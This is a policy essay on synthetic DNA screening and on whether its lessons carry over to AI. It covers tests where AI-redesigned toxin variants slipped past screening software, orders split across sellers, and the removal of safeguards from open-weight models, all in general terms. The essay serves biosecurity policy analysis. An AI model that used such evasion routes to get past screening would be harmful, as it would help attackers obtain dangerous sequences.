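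Industry and government were extensively involved in these studies, which addresses part of the consortium's complaint. But outsiders cannot check how many sellers failed or how serious the failures were. The researchers had good reason for secrecy, since a full report would show which weaknesses to exploit. Sentinel Bio employees wrote the essay, and Sentinel Bio funds screening projects and supported EBRC's test, so they are not neutral judges either.

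Interviews support the finding that quality varies. *Screening State of Play* (Kane and Parker, 2024) bases its account of the industry on 18 interviews with sellers and other interested parties. Most sellers followed the same broad steps, including human review of flagged orders. But according to Epstein and colleagues, the interviews also showed that screening sensitivity differed between companies, which Kane and Parker blamed on the lack of standard oversight.

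### Proteins redesigned by AI

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian et al., *Science*, October 2025) tested whether screening software still recognises dangerous proteins after an AI program has redesigned them. Microsoft led the study, which included scientists from DNA sellers and makers of screening software.

The project began with a small trial in 2023. Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and two colleagues used AI to design alternative versions of the toxin ricin. Nearly all the designs passed screening at four DNA companies, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper.

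WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that the team then generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins. The screening software missed thousands of them. After the software makers updated their programs, a second trial caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec.

The 97 per cent applies only to the sequences the team considered most dangerous, not to all 75,000. The software makers had also worked with the researchers to fix this weakness. Their success shows how quickly they can repair a known fault, but it is weaker evidence of how they would cope with a new one.

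Nobody knows how many of the redesigned proteins would have been harmful, because the team never made them. A later laboratory study, *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, investigated this with harmless proteins. IFP reports that a few harmless proteins, redesigned in a similar way, did not reliably keep their biological function. The original weakness may therefore have been less dangerous than the number of undetected variants suggests, although the sample was small and design programs have improved since 2023.

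After the first trial, a biosecurity official from the US National Security Council advised the researchers against distributing their paper, The Tech reports. They had the software fixed before publishing and withheld the sensitive data and methods. Other researchers can apply through IBBIS to see the withheld material.

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports encouraging results from a newer test of four updated programs on short pieces of redesigned proteins. Two programs reliably detected pieces as short as 50 bases without further changes, which exceeded the US framework's standard. The other two improved after an upgrade. Horvitz still thinks developers urgently need other approaches to screening, because AI design will keep advancing.

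All these tests started from proteins already known to be dangerous. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting which entirely new proteins could do harm would be a significant future challenge. Software that compares orders with a list is unlikely to do this well.

### How much of the market screens

Good screening software helps only if DNA sellers use it. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* (Franz, 2026) reports that IGSC members hold most of the world's commercial capacity for making DNA, so an ordinary order probably goes to a company that has promised to screen.

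The number of companies matters more for security than their size, because someone who wants to avoid checks needs only one seller that does not screen. IFP counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, with about 33 per cent in China, 25 per cent in the United States and 11 per cent in the EU. Up to five times as many companies make oligos, short pieces of DNA that are harder to screen because they contain less information about their purpose.

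The influenza exercise covered 38 sellers, about a fifth of the number that IFP counts, and the sample may not be representative.

IFP describes a German seller that began using a premium screening program because its customers wanted to remain eligible for research grants under US funding rules. Nobody has published a reliable count of the companies that screen every order.

### Machines that make DNA without a seller

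Companies that sell synthetic DNA don't see what a laboratory makes on its own benchtop synthesiser. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* reports that current machines can make only sequences shorter than 120 base pairs and are not yet a practical alternative to ordering from commercial sellers. A typical gene is more than 12 times that length.

This gap may close as the technology improves. IFP says few benchtop machines are in use today but expects them to become more common and produce longer sequences. Manufacturers can build in screening that works offline. Doing so now would be far easier than altering thousands of machines later, yet IFP knows of nobody working full-time on the problem. None of the published tests described above examined benchtop machines, so there is no comparable evidence of how well their safeguards work.

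### What screening costs

Free programs can check thousands of base pairs per second, so most of the cost of screening comes from looking up the customer's publications and employers and searching sanctions lists. IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI. The AI-assisted checks were at least as accurate as the human reviewer's. The table compares these costs with IFP's range of $70 to $210 for a typical gene-length order.

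| Customer check | Cost | Share of a $70 order | Share of a $210 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | $14.04 | 20 per cent | 7 per cent |
| AI-assisted | $1.18 | 1.7 per cent | 0.6 per cent |

A seller can spread the cost over several orders from the same customer, so the usual cost per order may be lower than in the table. A shared credential would reduce it further, because a researcher who buys from three companies must now pass three separate checks.

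False alarms add to the cost of screening and make honest customers wait. Suppose again that a human review of a flagged order costs $50. If software wrongly flags one harmless order in 100, these reviews add an average of 50 cents to each order. If it wrongly flags one in ten, they add $5.

A detection rate is hard to judge without the false-alarm rate. A program that flagged every order would catch every dangerous one, but it would be impractical for any company to use. IFP says that SecureDNA produces few false alarms even on very short sequences. Comparing programs fairly would require a common set of test sequences, which does not exist yet. Epstein and colleagues report that an industry group formed to support such test sets had not issued any by June 2026. According to IFP, the group has made progress toward them, classifying over 1.1 million sequences by risk.

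Careful sellers pay for screening, while their rivals can avoid it. Weathers (2025), in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, says that screening is still fairly cheap, but that its growing share of costs may tempt some sellers to stop. Gammack, who runs a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that such companies are asking the government to regulate them.

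Universities and other buyers also bear some of the burden. According to Wang Fang, Esvelt expects the new US policy to create a lot of work for biosafety officers. In *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight*, Gillum and Moritz warn that understaffed institutions may end up with oversight that "looks thorough on paper" but adds little protection.

### Whether screening deters attacks

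The tests can measure whether cooperating sellers and software makers detect hazards they already know about, but not how many people never place an order because they fear getting caught. IFP considers this deterrent effect, together with reports to the police, at least as important as refusing orders.

A simplified version of IFP's model shows why deterrence matters. Suppose a person with bad intentions cannot tell which sellers screen and picks one at random. Let c be the share of sellers that screen and e the probability that screening catches the order. After each refusal, the person gives up or gets caught with probability r, and otherwise tries again. The probability of eventually obtaining the DNA is

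P = (1 − c·e) ÷ (1 − c·e·(1 − r))

The next table uses e = 0.9 and two invented values of r.

| Sellers that screen | Success if r = 0.1 | Success if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 98 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 92 per cent | 71 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 80 per cent | 44 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 53 per cent | 18 per cent |

Screening by a few sellers achieves little in either case. At 80 per cent coverage, IFP's goal for 2030, the result depends heavily on r, which none of the published tests measured. In IFP's fuller model, which also includes people who are deterred before they order anything, the benefits rise quickly once more than 50 to 60 per cent of sellers screen, but this finding also depends on assumptions about how people would behave.

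The model works best if outsiders cannot tell which sellers screen. IFP therefore opposes public lists of sellers that screen, because they would help an attacker find those that don't. The list of approved suppliers planned under the new US policy will help honest buyers, but it could weaken deterrence wherever other sellers are still allowed not to screen.

IFP's evidence for deterrence comes from car theft. Some American cities introduced hidden radio trackers in the 1980s and 1990s, and thefts fell sharply although fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one. Thieves could not tell which cars to avoid. Researchers could measure the drop because car theft is common. They could not measure a similar drop in attacks using synthetic DNA, because there is no known case of anyone using it to build a biological weapon.

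The absence of attacks does not prove that screening works. If attacks happened at random at a steady average rate of one every eight years, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of none in the 24 years since scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. The record therefore does not show whether screening has reduced the threat or the threat was always very small. An attacker might also use a method that doesn't need synthetic DNA. Gigi Gronvall, quoted by Wang Fang, calls screening necessary but only one of many tools, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

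This uncertainty also affects estimates of whether screening is worth its cost. IFP cites an analysis by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which found that mandatory screening in the UK would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent. The net benefit would be £150 million a year, which implies annual costs of about £60 million. The benefits are the damage avoided by preventing pandemics, so the estimate depends on how many attacks screening would prevent.

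## Whether the screening model fits AI

Sellers of synthetic DNA and providers of closed AI models both try to find a few dangerous customers among many honest ones. The table compares what they sell and what can go wrong.

| Feature | Synthetic DNA | Answers from a closed AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer gets | molecules, shipped to an address | text, delivered within seconds |
| List of dangerous items | possible for known pathogens and toxins | possible for harmful subjects, but not for training data |
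| Number of sellers | about 200 for gene-length DNA, and up to five times as many for oligos | a few frontier developers, plus cloud companies and resellers |
| Who gains from screening | mainly the public | the provider, and sometimes the public |
| What one failure releases | DNA for one customer, who might turn it into a virus | material for a student model, which its developer might publish |
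| Whether the buyer can then make more | yes, in a laboratory | yes, by copying a file |
| Skill still needed | a lot, to assemble and grow a virus | a lot to train a good student, but little to use one |

### What a seller can recognise

Software can check a DNA order against a list of dangerous sequences because the hazard lies in the sequence itself. A stretch of the smallpox genome is suspicious whoever orders it. Training data can't be recognized by its content in the same way. The thousand questions behind the s1 model covered ordinary academic subjects, and a student revising for an exam could have asked any of them. They became training data only when the researchers saved the answers and fine-tuned a model on them, which the provider could not see. A provider can only guess at that purpose from the pattern of requests.

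DNA sellers have a milder version of this problem. The MIT team split its influenza order among 38 companies, so no seller saw the whole genome. But each piece still came from a known virus, which every seller could screen for.

Lists work better in AI for requests that are harmful in themselves. In her Senate testimony, Toner described distillation as one of several kinds of misuse that providers try to detect, along with cyberattacks, scams and child sexual abuse material. A provider can refuse questions about making a pathogen, much as a DNA seller refuses orders for the pathogen's genes. Such refusals only partly protect against dangerous copies, because an imitator can collect harmless programming answers, and programming skill probably carries over to hacking.

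Record-keeping is easier to transfer to AI than lists are, and Anthropic has already used account data to link requests to particular companies. The open letter that FAI helped to organise argues that people who know they can be traced are less likely to misuse DNA. That may be true of someone who would go to prison, but being traced did not deter Moonshot. Anthropic named the company in February 2026, and by September had linked it to almost seven times as many exchanges as it had in February.

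### Who has a reason to screen

A DNA seller that turns down a suspicious order loses the sale, and the benefit of preventing an attack goes to everyone else.

AI providers lose customers when someone copies their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore built defences against copying before any law required them to. This makes AI the easier case on this point, but providers have a commercial reason to stop only the copying that costs them money. A small group that spends $20,000 on a provider's answers to train a model for one harmful purpose does not threaten the provider's sales.

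Resellers and cloud companies, which profit from heavy use, most closely resemble a DNA seller that saves money by not screening. A legal duty to check customers would probably have more effect if it covered these intermediaries than if it covered only frontier developers.

### What a single failure releases

A DNA seller whose screening fails once has supplied one customer, but an imitator who gets past an AI provider's defences once can publish the student model's weights, and others can then obtain that model without having to get past the provider.

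This changes how good a defence has to be. In the simplified version of IFP's model, a determined buyer had an 18 per cent chance of getting the DNA if every seller screened and half of the refused buyers gave up or got caught. Out of ten such buyers, about two would succeed on average. Now suppose that ten imitators each have an 18 per cent chance of copying a model, and that anyone who succeeds publishes it. The chance that the copy becomes public is

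1 − 0.82¹⁰ = 86 per cent

The figures are invented, and not all real imitators publish their models. Even so, a defence that stops four in five attempts would hardly delay the spread of an AI model that many people are trying to copy, though it would be a real achievement in DNA screening.

DNA is more dangerous in another respect, because a virus spreads without anyone's help and a single successful attacker could be enough. Still, few people have the skill to get that far, which helps screening.

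Governments also have more influence over DNA sellers than over developers that give away their model weights. Franz expects even Chinese sellers to follow a US law to keep their American customers. Open-weight developers depend much less on American customers, and no one inspects downloads at the border.

### Benchtop machines and open-weight models

Benchtop synthesisers seem to be the part of the DNA business most like open-weight AI. A laboratory with its own machine can make DNA without sending an order to a seller, just as someone can run an open-weight model without sending requests to a provider. In both cases, the maker has to build in any safeguards before releasing the product.

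A DNA synthesizer is far easier to control. It has a manufacturer, a buyer and a delivery address, and its owner has to keep buying chemicals for it. Current machines cannot make a whole gene. The new US policy already restricts what federally funded laboratories may run on them, and the signatories of the FAI letter want Congress to require manufacturers to screen requests.

Open weights have no comparable lock. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that a small team with access to a model's weights can remove its safeguards cheaply. A benchtop machine would be equivalent only if it could print whole genes, its owner could remove its lock, and it could be copied for free.

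The chips that run a model are a better match for the machine, since they are physical goods made by a few manufacturers. Some researchers have proposed building controls into them. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner doubts that these controls would stop terrorists, but thinks that with much more technical work they could help the United States and China verify an agreement on advanced AI.

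### Customer checks for computing power

Because a model's answers are hard to screen, some proposals would instead check the people who rent computing power. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) borrows the idea from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to identify their clients and report suspicious activity.

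Under the scheme, a cloud company would use the chip-hours it already bills to calculate each customer's total operations. Any customer approaching a set threshold would have to give proof of incorporation, name its directors and owners, and describe what the computing was for. The cloud company would report high-risk customers to the US government. It could also cut off a customer at once, whereas a government cannot take back an exported chip.

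Screening in banking has had problems that could recur with AI. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Customers then began splitting transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. Egan and Heim expect AI developers to try the same by dividing a large project among several cloud companies, so they want those companies to share information. They also cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion preventing financial crime in 2022, though they expect their own scheme to affect very few customers.

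Egan and Heim suggest starting with a threshold at about the amount of computing used to train models such as GPT-4, so their scheme would affect few customers. They say such models cost an estimated $50 million to train. One fine-tuning pass for the 32-billion-parameter student costs about $2,200, less than 1/20,000 as much. Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would miss smaller models, including some that already raise concerns about weapons, but they argue that a threshold low enough to catch every model would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. Their scheme could identify a company that trains its own large base model, but not a group that downloads one and fine-tunes it.

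A cloud company would also struggle to confirm what a customer was doing. Training and running a model can both use a lot of computing, so heavy use alone doesn't show which one the customer is doing, and some cloud services are designed to keep the provider from seeing the customer's data. Egan and Heim suggest looking at how the rented chips are connected, which the provider already knows and which differs between training and running a model.

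The US government has adopted or considered several parts of the scheme, but has not adopted all of it. In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed requiring US cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. The AGORA policy database's entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as a proposal in a copy dated March 2025.

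One obstacle was BIS's 2009 interpretation that selling access to computing power was not an export, which the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Congress began to change this with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access directly. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In its guide to the bill, the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) described it as awaiting action in the Senate Banking Committee.

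A customer check became binding three days after the House vote, as part of a rule that relaxed export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case approval of chip sales to China, up to the level of Nvidia's H200. Among other conditions, the exporter must certify that the buyer will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also list remote users with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or any of seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

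The rule relies on a Chinese buyer to check its own customers, much as the 2024 framework relied on DNA sellers to declare their own compliance. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of exporters' certifications, but it has less access to a data centre in China than to a DNA company in California.

In June, two members of Congress introduced a weaker measure, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), from the news agency IANS.

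The November rule on remote access goes furthest. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) states that the aim is to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips. A data centre now has to know who its large customers are. The rule also counts linked data centres together, which will make it harder for those customers to split a project the way bank customers split transactions.

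In some cases the data centre must also know what a customer does with the chips. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports an exemption for recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies. A customer could claim to be running one while training a language model, and Egan and Heim had already called such claims hard to verify.

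A DNA seller examines the order as well as the customer, so an order from a legitimate laboratory in any country can still raise an alarm. The 2026 chip rules instead mainly sort customers by nationality, so a European or American group could rent a large cluster without triggering them, whatever it planned to train.

### Delaying the spread to gain time

A different response is to accept that abilities will spread and prepare for their arrival. In 2025 Toner gave the name "adaptation buffer" to the period between the moment people can see which dangerous ability is coming and the moment it becomes widely available. Its length can be written as

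buffer = warning time + capability gap

Warning time is the period between a clear forecast of an ability and the first frontier model that has it. Six months of warning and a seven-month gap before imitators match that ability would give defenders 13 months. Better testing and forecasting lengthen the warning, while restricted release and measures against copying lengthen the gap.

In the invented example, where the follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power, copying shortened the gap from nine months to five. Preventing copying would therefore keep the gap four months longer, which could be valuable if governments and companies used the time.

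Like Pilz, Heim and Brown, Toner bases her case on how quickly any fixed ability gets cheaper after someone first achieves it. A government can keep watching the few companies at the frontier, but not everyone who can afford an older ability. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. A permanent ban on dangerous AI abilities would become more intrusive and less effective in the same way.

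Bernardi and colleagues had made a similar argument a year earlier. They cite an estimate that the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3. They compare adaptation to preparations for climate change, which reduce the damage from warming without reducing the warming.

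They describe five steps from a new ability to the damage it does: a developer creates it, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Export controls and defences against distillation act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the other three. In their example of fraudulent emails, a company can make staff contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise the emails, or limit what a thief gains from a successful one.

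In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more sceptical of controls. They argue that limits on nuclear weapons have been somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to do without, and that AI has no equivalent. Keeping a dangerous ability scarce for years would require restricting open-weight models and even API access. They support spending on society's defences instead, and regard chip export controls as a modest measure that causes a delay of months at most.

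The measured gaps mostly support the estimate of months. Anthropic tried to use such a gap when it restricted the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026. The Center for Public Policy and Private Enterprise's *The Deferral Trap* describes Project Glasswing, which let selected partners use the model to secure software before others had equivalent abilities. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity executive, told Platformer in *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up. Epoch AI reported a similar gap in hacking skills, six to seven months, in October.

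### Objections to relying on the buffer

Six months may be enough to repair a widely used program, but public policy takes longer. The new US policy on DNA screening came after two decades of debate, and its 340-day phase-in alone is longer than most estimates of the gap between frontier and open-weight models. Governments would have to begin well before a frontier model has the dangerous ability, based on a forecast.

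Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the delay to politics. Improving defences takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies and companies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few AI developers. This also weakens their own proposal, because a government that has been slow to prepare may be slow again. They accept this and want to fix the ordinary policymaking process, but AI companies will keep releasing models while that happens.

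Some people would rather slow AI down. One reader replied to Toner by asking why society should speed up its adaptation if countries could agree to limit new frontier models. Another worried that the world might be unable to change course after letting dangerous abilities spread. A commenter on *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap*, a LessWrong article, hoped that China and the United States would agree to keep the most dangerous AI development to themselves. The commenter thought this unlikely for now, but possible once both governments recognised the danger.

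Such an agreement could work for the largest training runs but would be much harder to apply to imitators, who can fine-tune a published model on one server. Toner makes the same distinction about chip export controls, which she calls useless against someone with eight chips in a basement but much more realistic for limiting who can build a frontier cluster.

The buffer also helps less where attackers have a lasting advantage. *You Don't Understand the Offense Defense Balance Pt 1* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as seeing "an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology", although he thinks new technology could shift it. An attacker needs one virus that works, while defenders may need vaccines, protective equipment and hospital beds for millions, which is more than they could prepare in a few extra months.

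Toner does not promise that adaptation will succeed. She is pessimistic about a world where several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic disruption and AI systems that people struggle to control. She also supports limited measures to delay the spread of dangerous abilities, such as keeping new frontier models private for a time. When she questions people who call for nonproliferation, many turn out to want a delay of a year or two, which is fairly close to her position. They still disagree about how much freedom to give up for each month of delay, and whether anyone will use the extra time well.

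### DNA screening as a defence against AI misuse

DNA screening may be more useful to AI policy as a defence than as a model to imitate. In Bernardi and colleagues' scheme, it acts at the third step, when someone tries to use a dangerous ability, by limiting access to a resource they need. Toner lists it among the measures to pursue during the buffer.

Screening DNA orders has the advantage of not depending on which model the attacker used. A frontier model, a model distilled from it and an open-weight model without refusals could all give the same advice on building a virus, but none of them can supply the DNA. The attacker still has to order it, make it on a machine or extract it from a natural sample, and then do the laboratory work. A seller that checks the order can stop the plan even if every control on the model has failed. Kapoor and Narayanan add that better screening helps whether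 or not the threat comes from AI, so the money is not wasted if fears about AI prove exaggerated.

This helps explain why the heads of several AI companies signed the FAI letter. The letter states that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. As expert knowledge becomes easier to obtain, stopping attackers depends more on the physical steps. AI companies cannot recall an ability once someone has copied it into a published model, so they benefit from a check at a later stage.

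The physical barrier could also weaken as benchtop machines improve, and the new US policy leaves gaps. Screening all orders, including jobs run on these machines, would therefore limit the harm from a copied model more than most rules aimed at copying would.

Hacking has no equivalent checkpoint, because an attacker with a capable model needs only a computer and a connection. Defenders have to repair the targets instead. Kapoor and Narayanan note that for years free tools have found software flaws faster than people can, and that defenders adopted those tools themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan are less confident about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which often lack the staff to find and fix flaws in their software.
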